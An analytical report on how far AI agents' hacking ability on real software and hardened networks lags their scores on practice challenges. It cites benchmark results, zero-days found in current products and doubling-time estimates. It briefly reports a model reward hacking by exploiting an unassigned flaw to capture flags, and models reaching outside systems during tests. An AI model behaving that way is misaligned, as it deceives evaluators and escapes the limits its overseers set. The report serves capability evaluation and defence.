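Mythos Preview was only slightly better than Opus 4.8 at causing crashes, but far better at writing exploits. On Firefox, it wrote eight exploits and Opus 4.8 wrote two. That difference alone is not conclusive, because one at least as large would occur by chance about 6% of the time if the two models were equally good. The Windows results show the same pattern more strongly. Among the older models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each exploited one Firefox flaw, and Opus 4.5 exploited none.

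Opus 4.6 exploited one Firefox flaw in this study and Mythos Preview exploited eight different ones, compared with 2 and 181 successful attempts in the earlier trial. This eightfold improvement is much smaller than the earlier 90-fold one, but close to the tenfold improvement on ExploitGym. Mythos Preview was also more consistent. When Xiao and colleagues gave each model 50 attempts at causing each Firefox crash, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on 7 of the 18 flaws, while Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 each did so on only one.

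The Windows result is among the strongest evidence on real code, because the flaws were too recent for the models to have memorized and the protections were on. Mythos Preview succeeded on 38% of the Windows flaws, compared with 5% of ExploitGym tasks with protections on. Having three tries on Windows instead of one may explain some of the difference. The choice of flaws probably matters more, because Microsoft had judged that all 21 Windows flaws let a user gain privileges, whereas many of ExploitGym's flaws are just crashes found by automatic testing.

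Human judgments of difficulty did not reliably predict what Mythos Preview could do. Microsoft had rated exploitation as unlikely or less likely for 14 of the 21 flaws. The model triggered 13 of those 14 and wrote a full exploit for one rated "unlikely".

Neither the cost nor the time needed would have stopped an attacker. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total, about $2,000 each. Mythos Preview finished its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour, using a patch that was public 18 days before users received it in Firefox 148. Half of the Firefox patches in the study were public for at least 19 days before release.

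The study still leaves out much of a real attack. The Firefox agents attacked a standalone JavaScript engine, so they didn't have to escape the browser's sandbox. The Windows agents already had an account on the machine. Neither group had to find a victim, deliver the exploit or avoid detection.

### Scores on both kinds of test

Few models have published scores on both a comparable practice test and a test that requires full exploits for known flaws. The table uses Wang and colleagues' ExploitGym results for the Claude models and OpenAI's revised version for the others. The practice scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra come from Irregular's short tasks.

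| Model | Practice test | Practice score | Known-flaw test | Known-flaw score | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Cybench | About 100%, in 30 tries | ExploitGym | 1.7% | 98 | Undefined |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Cybench | 100% | ExploitGym | 17.5% | 83 | Undefined |
| Claude Mythos Preview | AISI expert tasks | 73% | ExploitGym | 17.5% | 56 | 2.5 |
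| GPT-5.6 Sol | Irregular | 85% | ExploitGym, revised | 30.3% | 55 | 2.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Irregular | 100% | ExploitGym, revised | 42.4% | 58 | Undefined |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Irregular | 85% | ExploitBench | 78.5% | 7 | 0.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Irregular | 100% | ExploitBench | 100% | 0 | Undefined |

The gap between scores on practice challenges and on real code shrank by about 16 percentage points from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. All of this came from better results on real code, but practice scores were already at the maximum, so the gap in points could only shrink.

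It is impossible to tell whether the gap in log-odds also shrank. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview's odds of success were about 12.5 times those of Opus 4.6. Suppose, for illustration, that Opus 4.6 solved 90% of the Cybench puzzles on a single try. For the gap in log-odds to stay the same, Mythos Preview would have to solve 99.1% of them. An agent with that success rate has about a 70% chance of solving all 40 puzzles in one pass, so a perfect score would be likely even if the gap had not shrunk.

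From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the gap between practice and real-code scores widened by 3 points if ExploitGym represents real code and disappeared if ExploitBench does. The gap between practice and ExploitGym scores probably widened in log-odds too. Astra's odds of success on ExploitGym were about 1.7 times Sol's, and an equal improvement on Irregular's practice tasks would have raised the score from 85% to only about 91%. If 65% of the ExploitGym flaws are exploitable, excluding the rest raises that figure to about 92%, still well below Astra's actual 100%. This is weak evidence, because a model could get a perfect score on a small set of tasks by luck, but practice scores were still rising quickly too.

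Measured as a ratio of success rates, the gap between practice tasks and real flaws narrowed from Sol to Astra, though it widened in percentage points. With ExploitGym as the test of real flaws, Sol succeeded 2.8 times as often on practice tasks as on real flaws, and Astra 2.4 times as often.

The time lag is more informative here, because it is based on practice scores from before the tests were saturated. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, solved about 17% of Cybench. Mythos Preview reached the same success rate on ExploitGym 22 months later. The lag looks shorter for OpenAI's models. GPT-5 solved 27% of the company's CTFs in August 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol, previewed ten months later, solved 30% of the revised ExploitGym. The two lags come from different practice tests with different numbers of tries, so they don't show that the lag is falling, but they suggest that agents have reached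 a given success rate on hard real flaws about one to two years after reaching it on practice challenges. The lag for higher success rates is unknown, because no published ExploitGym score has reached the 76% that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max achieved on OpenAI's CTFs in November 2025, and no score can reach it if only 65% of the flaws are exploitable.

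## Success on unknown flaws and whole networks

Attackers seldom get a description of the flaw, and they often need to break into more than one machine. Agents that aren't told what is wrong with a current product still fail more often than they succeed. But the success rate more than doubled between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, two OpenAI models released a few months apart.

### The gap for two recent models

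In September 2026, Irregular tested both models on short practice tasks and on FrontierCyber, which gives the agent a goal and a current product with no planted flaws. Because the same company ran both kinds of test on both models, this is the closest equivalent of AutoAdvExBench for models from 2026. Irregular sorts the FrontierCyber challenges into four tiers by expected difficulty.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
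|---|---|---|
| Short vulnerability tasks | 85% | 100% |
| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 34 (15%) | 86 (38%) |
| Easy tier | 14% | 63% |
| Medium tier | 15% | 30% |
| Hard tier | 17% | 39% |
| Elite tier | 0% | 0% |

The gap in success between practice tasks and real products fell from 70 points to 62, because success rose by 15 points on the practice tasks and by 23 on FrontierCyber.

Astra scored 100% on the practice tasks, so its score may understate how much better it is than Sol at such tasks. On FrontierCyber, Astra's odds of success were about three and a half times Sol's. The same improvement in odds on the practice tasks would have raised the score from 85% to only 95%. The gap in log-odds between the practice tasks and FrontierCyber may therefore have stayed the same or even grown.

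There are too few practice tasks to settle this. An agent with a true success rate of 95% would get through 20 runs without failing about 36% of the time. Irregular's short tasks include only 22 challenges in three subjects. If about seven of them concern vulnerabilities, each is worth about 14 points, more than the 8-point narrowing. The improvement on FrontierCyber is much more certain, at 23 points, give or take about 8.

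Sol's gap of 70 points, or 3.5 log-odds, is wider than any in AutoAdvExBench, although Sol is far stronger than the models of 2025. The gap is probably wider because current commercial products are harder targets than research code. The size of the gap depends as much on the choice of real code as on the choice of practice code.

The highest achievable score on FrontierCyber is unknown, because Irregular plants no flaws and some of the goals may be impossible to reach. The Elite challenges seem the most likely to be impossible, but they can't explain most of Astra's failures. If the tier percentages count solved challenges, as the totals do, the success rates in the other tiers imply that no more than about 30 of the 226 challenges are Elite. Without them, Astra's success rate would be at most 44%.

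Irregular did not predict difficulty very accurately below the Elite tier. Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium ones. The Elite challenges do seem different. If there are even ten of them, a model with a 39% chance of solving each would fail all ten less than 1% of the time.

Astra improved on Sol more on FrontierCyber than on ExploitGym, which tests the exploitation of known flaws. Its odds of success on ExploitGym were 1.7 times Sol's, about half the improvement on FrontierCyber. The comparison is only suggestive because the tests differ in their budgets and targets, but if models were improving most slowly at finding their own way into systems, we would expect the opposite result. Astra's successes on FrontierCyber also cost substantially less than Sol's, at the same price per token.

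### Zero-days in current products

During the FrontierCyber tests, Astra found and exploited several zero-days that Sol had missed. Irregular describes three of them in general terms, because some of the products may still be vulnerable.

The most serious flaw is in a widely used open-source database system. An attacker who can reach the server over the network could run commands on it and read its data. The flaw affected several versions, including the latest. Astra also ran unauthorized code through a flaw in the JavaScript engine of a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, so a real attacker would need a second flaw to escape the sandbox. The third flaw let an app on an up-to-date mobile device change or delete text messages when it had permission only to read them.

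The model had to overcome much more protection in some of these examples than in others, and Irregular concludes that Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

OpenAI's own tests produced stronger results. OpenAI reports that in assessments led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user account to full control. On OpenAI's set of 20 recent browser flaws, built to rule out contamination, Astra found two unknown flaws and used them in an attack, although the test only asked it to exploit known ones.

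These results don't necessarily contradict Irregular's. Experts may have picked promising targets or helped the model in other ways, and hardened products may be better protected in one test than in another. OpenAI also doesn't say how many attempts failed, so its examples show that Astra can sometimes break a hardened product, but not how often. FrontierCyber better indicates how often Astra can break an ordinary product.

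OpenAI nevertheless concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. It had rated Sol one level lower, at High, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

### Attacks with many stages

A model can do well on separate tasks and still fail when it has to put them in the right order, choose between routes or recover from its own mistakes. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* uses complete attack scenarios for this reason. Each scenario has several phases, and the benchmark specifies what an attacker must achieve before each step is possible.

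In Irregular's tests, both OpenAI models did much worse on long attacks than on short ones. On short tasks in simulated networks, Sol succeeded 94% of the time and Astra 100%. On the long scenarios of CyScenarioBench, Sol averaged 27% and Astra 59%. The gap between short and long tasks fell from 67 percentage points with Sol to 41 with Astra. Astra also solved one scenario that no earlier OpenAI model had solved.

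Small improvements at each step can produce a large improvement over a whole attack. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, the agent has the same independent chance of completing each one, and a single failure ends the attack. A 27% success rate then corresponds to a 12% chance of failure at each step, and a 59% success rate to a 5% chance. Cutting the failure rate per step by a little more than half would double the agent's success rate on the scenario.

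Scores on CyScenarioBench have risen quickly from a very low start. Epoch AI lists scores of 0% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 17% for Claude Opus 4.8, 29% for Claude Mythos Preview and 37% for Claude Mythos 5, and confirmed with Irregular that results from different developers are comparable. Astra scored 59% in September, about double the score of Mythos Preview, which came out in April.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

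AISI tests long, multi-step attacks in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. In its first two ranges, AISI gave the agent initial access and placed vulnerabilities along a route through the network. It didn't tell the agent where the vulnerabilities were, but a way through was guaranteed to exist. These ranges are therefore practice targets, though much longer than a CTF.

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small company's network. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the network has four separate parts and about 20 machines in total. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. An agent may use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, which cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6.

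AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The three complete attacks account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its seven failed attempts averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

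The second range, Cooling Tower, concerns operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April. But the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is only weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

A month later, AISI tested a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the whole simulation, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

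| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | Not solved | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Nearly complete | – | Not solved |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | All 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | 12 of 12 |

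With ten attempts each, the difference between three successes and six could easily be due to chance. The first complete attacks on Cooling Tower make it more likely that the improvement is real. Epoch AI also found that the earlier version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5 at hacking and that the later one was clearly better, which explains some of the disagreement about how good the model was. Measuring the gap between practice code and real code also requires both scores to come from the same version.

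Mythos Preview found the ranges harder than AISI's narrow practice tasks, even the long ones. The newer version completed all six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. It failed four of ten attempts at The Last Ones with a limit 40 times as high. AISI can't tell whether an agent that stalls on a range lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. If the problem is keeping the plan going, general improvements in agents would also make them better attackers.

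Models kept making progress up to the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expects they would have got further with a larger budget.

The first two ranges are much easier than a well-protected network. They have no defenders or defensive software, and agents are not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded from the April results only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

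### Zero Energy, a network with no planted route

AISI built its hardest range, Zero Energy, to remove some of these weaknesses. The range simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on defending computer systems, reviewed its design.

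The network has three separately managed parts, for office work, administration and research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the network's main protections. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for their most sensitive work, the machines sign or encrypt their internal traffic, and software on the machines automatically blocks suspicious activity. The agent starts with a connection to the network but no account on it. It is told only to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research part.

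AISI did not deliberately build a route to this goal into the network, so Zero Energy is hard to classify as practice or real. It was built as a target, but it runs ordinary business software, and its builders tried to keep attackers out. In that respect it is closer to a real network than to The Last Ones.

GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The table gives the median time and cost of a solution for the two successful models.

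| Model | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73 million tokens, less than the limit for a single attempt on The Last Ones. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The newer model therefore needed well under half the time and money that the older one did. The success rates don't reflect this improvement because both models succeeded every time.

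The models also worked in ways AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned from different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. This is evidence that Astra's success doesn't depend entirely on having seen similar exercises, because an agent that could only recognize familiar flaws would do well on practice code but struggle on a network that had none.

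Models' success on hardened networks can quickly catch up with their success on weakly protected ones. Sol nearly completed The Last Ones, which is weakly protected, but never solved Zero Energy, which is hardened. Its successor, Astra, solved Zero Energy in every completed run. If Astra can also complete The Last Ones, the gap in success between the two ranges went from close to its maximum to about zero in one model generation.

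GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in a row show that it is reliable on Zero Energy, since they would happen less than 5% of the time if its true success rate were below 78%. But they don't show how many other networks it could take over. A model that finds one workable route through a network will probably find it again, so its success rate on any single network tends to be near either 0% or 100%. A test with 50 hardened networks might well have shown a more gradual improvement from Sol to Astra.

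The network also had an unintended weakness. A mistake in the router's configuration let a model make its connections appear to come from inside the network. The models could then reach the protected services without first breaking into the machines on the outside, so they skipped a stage of the attack that AISI had meant to include. Real networks have configuration mistakes too, but the result is weaker evidence about networks without them.

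Zero Energy was easier to attack than a well-run company network in several other ways. It had automatic protection but no security team, human or AI, to investigate alarms and respond. One important set of Windows protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onward, so the agents may have used flaws that its makers had fixed by November. OpenAI's safeguards were also off.

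Other simplifications could have made the network harder to attack than a typical one. It had no real users, who might fall for a trick or reuse a password, and no forgotten old machines like those that companies accumulate. It was also small and had no cloud services, which most organizations now rely on. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) concludes that the models can compromise a more secure network without human help, which is a fair reading as long as nobody is monitoring the network.

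Irregular found that Astra failed against fully hardened targets, but this does not necessarily conflict with success against whole networks. A network is only as secure as the weakest route through it, and an attacker can combine small weaknesses in many machines. Someone attacking a single well-protected product has fewer places to try. Networks may therefore become easy for agents to attack before the best-protected products do, although attacks on networks take more steps.

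### Vulnerabilities found by Project Glasswing partners

Test results have to serve as a proxy for real attacks, but people who use the models also provide some evidence. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave selected organizations access to find and fix flaws in their own software. This program, Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million in credits for running the model.

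The number of reported vulnerabilities then rose sharply. Epoch AI counted the flaws rated high or critical at 21 notable organizations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. It expected the May figure to grow because public records lag behind discovery.

Several partners praised Mythos Preview. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered it as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks reported that the newest models, including OpenAI's, did a year's worth of penetration testing in less than three weeks. Palo Alto Networks and the internet company Cloudflare found that Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped them decide which minor flaws to fix first. Amazon's cloud division reported that the model found further improvements even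 in some of the division's best-tested systems.

The dispute is over whether a better model or more spending explains the rise. If the number of flaws found per dollar stayed the same, spending 3.6 times as much would produce the same increase even if the models hadn't improved. With so much free credit available, a large rise in spending is quite likely. AISLE's tests of small models on isolated code suggest that older models could probably have found some of the flaws too.

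The partners' reports don't settle the matter, because none of them compares an old and a new model on the same software with the same budget. Epoch AI concluded in June that Mythos Preview was clearly much better at writing exploits but its practical advantage in finding flaws was uncertain.

Later results suggest that better models are at least part of the explanation. When Irregular tested Sol and Astra on the same version of FrontierCyber, Astra found zero-days that Sol had missed, at a lower cost per success. In OpenAI's study of the Linux kernel, the previously unknown flaws that GPT-6 Cyber exploited outnumbered all of Sol's exploits by more than three to one. These comparisons concern OpenAI's models from the second half of the year, so they don't show what caused the rise at Anthropic's partners in the spring, but they make it hard to argue that more recent discoveries come only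 from larger budgets.

### A modest result on curl

Mythos Preview's results were much less impressive on curl, a program and code library for transferring data over the internet. It found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Experts have examined curl's code unusually thoroughly, and its maintainers had reportedly used several AI tools on it before Project Glasswing. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more advanced flaws than those earlier tools had.

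Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI systems were already very good at finding vulnerabilities. That is plausible, but curl may also have had few flaws left to find, which would make it like a saturated benchmark. The result is good evidence that Mythos Preview does not find serious flaws in every program it examines, but weaker evidence about how it compares with older models on software that nobody has searched as carefully.

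Only one of the five reports was correct, but four false alarms are few for a search through a whole code base, and curl's maintainers remarked on how few there were. Cloudflare had a similar experience. Epoch AI attributes the low number of false alarms partly to the model's skill at writing exploits, because a working exploit confirms that a suspected flaw is real. This skill can make a search more useful even if the model doesn't find more flaws, because people have to check each report and can spend the time they save on false alarms fixing real flaws.

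In a similar test, AISI staff used several of the newest models over two weeks to look for configuration mistakes in a test copy of AISI's own research platform. No mistakes had been planted, and AISI found and fixed several real problems. As with most evidence from real use, there is no count of the mistakes the models missed, so we can't calculate a success rate.

### From discovered flaws to attacks

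Discoveries have continued to increase. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that by November, major technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

The lack of such a rise is weak evidence that agents are bad at attacking real systems, because developers restricted access to their strongest models and defenders used them first. Criminals also hide their failures and often their successes. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did reach outside systems during tests in the summer of 2026.

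Later in November, the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks. This can be true even if the exploitation of vulnerabilities has not risen overall, because some attackers may have switched to AI for attacks they would have made anyway. The attackers mostly combined freely available hacking programs with cheap downloadable models or resold access to commercial ones. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and that the programs gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. The attackers gained speed, scale and persistence at a lower cost, mainly against organizations that had neglected basic precautions.

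## The case for expecting the gap to narrow

The case for a narrowing gap has five parts. Models failed on real code in 2025 largely because they were poor programmers, and general training makes them better ones. Their scores on practice code are already near the maximum, but their scores on real code can still rise. Developers can train them on large numbers of real vulnerabilities, because software can check whether an exploit works. Longer runs help more on real code than on practice code. Finally, success on real code has risen quickly for two years and will probably keep rising. Some of these are reasons to expect better scores on real code, but not to expect real code to become easier relative to practice code.

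### General programming skill

Carlini and colleagues write that the weak point in real code is often "buried in a thousand lines of other irrelevant code". If poor programming caused the gap, removing the programming failures should close it. The March 2025 counts allow a rough test of this.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 40 of 51 real defenses. In 20 of those failures it didn't get the code to run in the required form, and in 9 it didn't make the code differentiable. If it had got all 51 running and succeeded at the same rate as on the 31 it did get running, its success rate would have been 35% (11/31). If it had also made all 51 differentiable and succeeded at the same rate as on the 22 that cleared both steps, the rate would have been 50% (11/22).

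| Success rate | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Real defenses, actual result | 12% | 22% |
| Real defenses, if all had run | 40% | 35% |
| Real defenses, if all had also been differentiable | 50% | 50% |
| Practice defenses, actual result | 75% | 54% |

By this estimate, difficulty getting code to run explains a little under half of each model's gap. Adding the second step explains most of the rest for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but leaves a 25-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The estimate probably overstates how much of the gap comes from programming difficulty, because code that is hard to run may also be hard to break, and making a defense differentiable takes some knowledge of attacks as well as programming.

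Models have become much better programmers since then. Carlini and colleagues noted in March 2025 that the best score on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing reported problems in real software, had already risen from 4% to 55% in under a year. METR, a research non-profit, tracks the length of the programming tasks that models can complete. From METR's results, AISI calculates that this length has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, who built the original SCONE-bench in 2025, attribute the rise in thefts from smart contracts to better use of tools, recovery from errors and persistence on long tasks, none of which is specific to hacking. They didn't test this interpretation separately.

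Getting code to run is no longer what stops agents, which weakens this argument. ExploitGym and ExploitBench supply a working copy of the target, yet most models still failed on most of the flaws in the first published results. The GPT-5.6 agent that Wijayadi and colleagues tested triggered 88% of the flaws but exploited 20%. Poor programming therefore explains the failures of 2025 better than those of 2026. But writing an exploit also involves repeatedly writing, running and correcting code, and models have improved at this very quickly too.

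Better programming also helps models attack practice code. AISI estimated a doubling every 4.7 months for short, self-contained hacking tasks, close to the 4.2 months for programming. Coding progress narrows the gap only if attacking real code takes more programming skill than attacking practice code. The 2025 counts suggest that it did, at least for research code.

### Practice scores at the ceiling

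GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on Irregular's short practice tasks and 38% on current products. Because the practice score can't go any higher, any later improvement at attacking the products will narrow the 62-point gap.

Because Astra's score on practice code is already perfect, any rise in scores on real code would narrow the gap. But a perfect practice score is no reason to expect that rise. Astra's successors could stay at 38% on real code for years, leaving the gap at 62 points. The reasons to expect improvement have to come from the other parts of the case.

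The arithmetic also holds only while the tests stay the same, and evaluators replace tests that models have solved. If Irregular swapped its short tasks for harder puzzles and Astra solved 60% of them, the measured gap would drop to 22 points. It could then grow again as models solved more of the new puzzles.

### Training on real vulnerabilities

Automatic checking used to be an advantage of practice code, since software can check a flag more easily than a break-in. Researchers have since built automatic checks for several kinds of real target. SCONE-bench copies a blockchain as it stood at a chosen moment, runs the agent's exploit on the copy and checks whether the agent gained at least 0.1 units of the blockchain's currency. ExploitBench checks the easier achievements by comparing the faulty browser engine with the repaired version, and the harder ones with functions built into the engine.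 Developers can use such checks to reward successful runs in training, as they do with CTFs.

Many tasks are available. CyberGym covers 1,507 flaws, and the original SCONE-bench covers 405 contracts. Cheng and colleagues have published the software and data for the updated SCONE-bench.

At least one company, the security firm Bugcrowd, sells this kind of training. It builds training environments from real vulnerabilities in open-source software, with real source code and automatic feedback, and is already working with some of the leading AI developers. Separate sets of tasks train a model to find flaws, trigger them, take control of a program, repair flaws and check new code for them. Bugcrowd has a commercial reason to make this training sound well established, and it doesn't name the developers or give any measure of how much the training helps. It also has a stake in the tests, because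 David Brumley, one of ExploitBench's two creators, works there. Still, its account is direct evidence that developers pay for training on real flaws.

Such training probably became more productive during 2026. A model that learns by trial and error needs some successes to learn from. Suppose it makes 16 independent attempts at each task, and every attempt has the same chance of success. At Claude Opus 4.6's 1.7% success rate on ExploitGym, it would succeed at least once on 24% of tasks, compared with 95% at Claude Mythos Preview's 17.5%. Actual tasks vary widely in difficulty, so the real difference is smaller, but a model that already writes some exploits has far more to learn from than one that writes almost none. Developers can also reward partial progress, such as the intermediate achievements in ExploitBench.

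Some of the skill gained from this kind of training evidently carries over to new code. Astra scored 39% on new browser flaws, a task that almost no model could do at the start of the year, and it has also found unknown flaws in current products. The training may still raise scores more than skill. Public records of old flaws supply both the training tasks and the benchmarks, so a model may learn the particular flaws it is later tested on. Astra's much higher score on older browser flaws, 100%, fits this worry.

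The checks can also go wrong. Bugcrowd considers building graders that resist reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the intended task) one of the hard parts of the job. In ExploitGym, for example, GPT-5.5 captured many of its flags by exploiting a flaw other than the assigned one. If a model can earn its reward through easy flaws, it gets less practice on hard ones.

### Longer runs

Another ten hours might help an agent attacking a browser, but not one that has already solved a puzzle in ten minutes. AISI found that agents were still getting further through its simulated networks at 100 million tokens, and that the newest models gained the most from a larger token budget. A larger budget also helped on its longest self-contained tasks, the six that would take an expert over eight hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and all six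 on every attempt without the limit.

Another estimate uses time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, worked with ten professional security experts to estimate horizons for hacking, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. With a limit of two million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI model for programming, had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours. When the researchers reran its failures with ten million tokens, the horizon rose to 10.5 hours, as *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, reports. Lyptus estimates that the horizon doubles every 5.7 months, so the larger budget was worth

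log₂(10.5/3.1) × 5.7 ≈ 10 months

of progress. This overstates the effect of longer runs. The researchers reran only the failures, so each failed task got a second try as well as more tokens, and no success could turn into a failure.

Most of this evidence comes from practice targets. AISI's networks and self-contained tasks were all built for testing, so they show that longer runs help on long tasks, but not that they help more on real code than on practice code. The most direct evidence on real code comes from ExploitGym, where raising the time limit from two hours to six helped Mythos Preview but not Opus 4.6. Nobody seems to have tested a longer limit on a matching set of practice exercises, though with practice scores already near 100%, it could add very little.

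The gap can narrow because models improve or because somebody pays for longer runs, but this distinction matters less as costs fall. Xiao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for a successful smart-contract exploit fell by about two-thirds from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, in just under six months, so an attacker with a fixed budget could afford about three times as many exploits. Extra tries, as opposed to longer tries, help recent models less than they helped older models, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to newer models finding the best attack in fewer runs.

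### Time horizons and doubling times

To estimate a time horizon, researchers compare a model's results with the time that people need for each task and fit an S-shaped curve. In a common form,

success rate = *σ*(*β* log₂(*h*/*t*))

where *t* is the expert's time on the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *β* describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The function *σ* again converts log-odds into a success rate.

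AISI prefers the 80% horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025 it estimated that horizons doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one model is left out. The human times are less reliable, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

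Peters (2025) made an earlier estimate in *Extending cyber task horizons* by applying METR's method to five benchmarks. The table compares the published doubling times.

| Source | What doubles | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|
| Peters | Hacking horizon, 50% | About 5 |
| Lyptus Research, models since 2019 | Hacking horizon, 50% | 9.8 |
| Lyptus Research, models since 2024 | Hacking horizon, 50% | 5.7 |
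| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking horizon, 50% and 80% | 8 |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking horizon, 80% | 4.7 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Money stolen from smart contracts | 1.3 |
| Cheng and colleagues, since Opus 4.5 | Money stolen from smart contracts | 0.7 |

In the formula, each doubling of *h* adds *β* to the log-odds of success on every task, practice or real. If real targets differ from exercises only in taking longer, the gap in log-odds stays the same, and success on real code follows success on practice code after a delay. For example, if a real target takes an expert 16 times as long as an exercise, models need four more doublings to do equally well on it. That would take 32 months at AISI's older rate and 19 months at its newer one. This is a good reason to expect high scores on real code before long, provided that the time an expert needs is a good measure of how hard real code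 is for models. It may not be, since AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and easily complete others that people find hard.

The smart-contract figures come entirely from real code, but the doubling times in dollars are a poor measure of skill. On contracts that criminals exploited after the models' training data ended, Xiao and colleagues found that simulated thefts rose about 920-fold in a year, from $5,000 to $4.6 million. The share of contracts exploited rose only 28-fold, from 2% to 56%. Two flaws accounted for 92% of the total value, and one model can also steal more than another through the same flaw. GPT-5 stole $1.12 million through one of the two, while Opus 4.5 stole $3.5 million through the same one.

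The 0.7-month doubling time is based on only 12 contracts, and that pace can't last. Another year of it would raise Mythos Preview's $35 million to about $5 trillion, and the model has already exploited all 12 contracts. The success rates are more informative. The 56% rate combines three models, counting a contract if at least one of them exploited it in eight tries, but Opus 4.5 alone exploited 13 of the 20 contracts that were attacked after its training data ended. By the end of 2025, models often succeeded against small, self-contained real programs.

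### Epoch AI's combined index

Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI combines about fifteen benchmarks into one number for each model. Its method, similar to that of Ho and colleagues, estimates the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark that together best fit the published scores, so the models don't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks. Epoch AI then compares each new model with the straight-line trend since early 2025.

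Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of this trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It reached a level in April 2026 that the trend would have reached around November. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Both models were clearly ahead, but the size of Mythos Preview's lead is quite uncertain.

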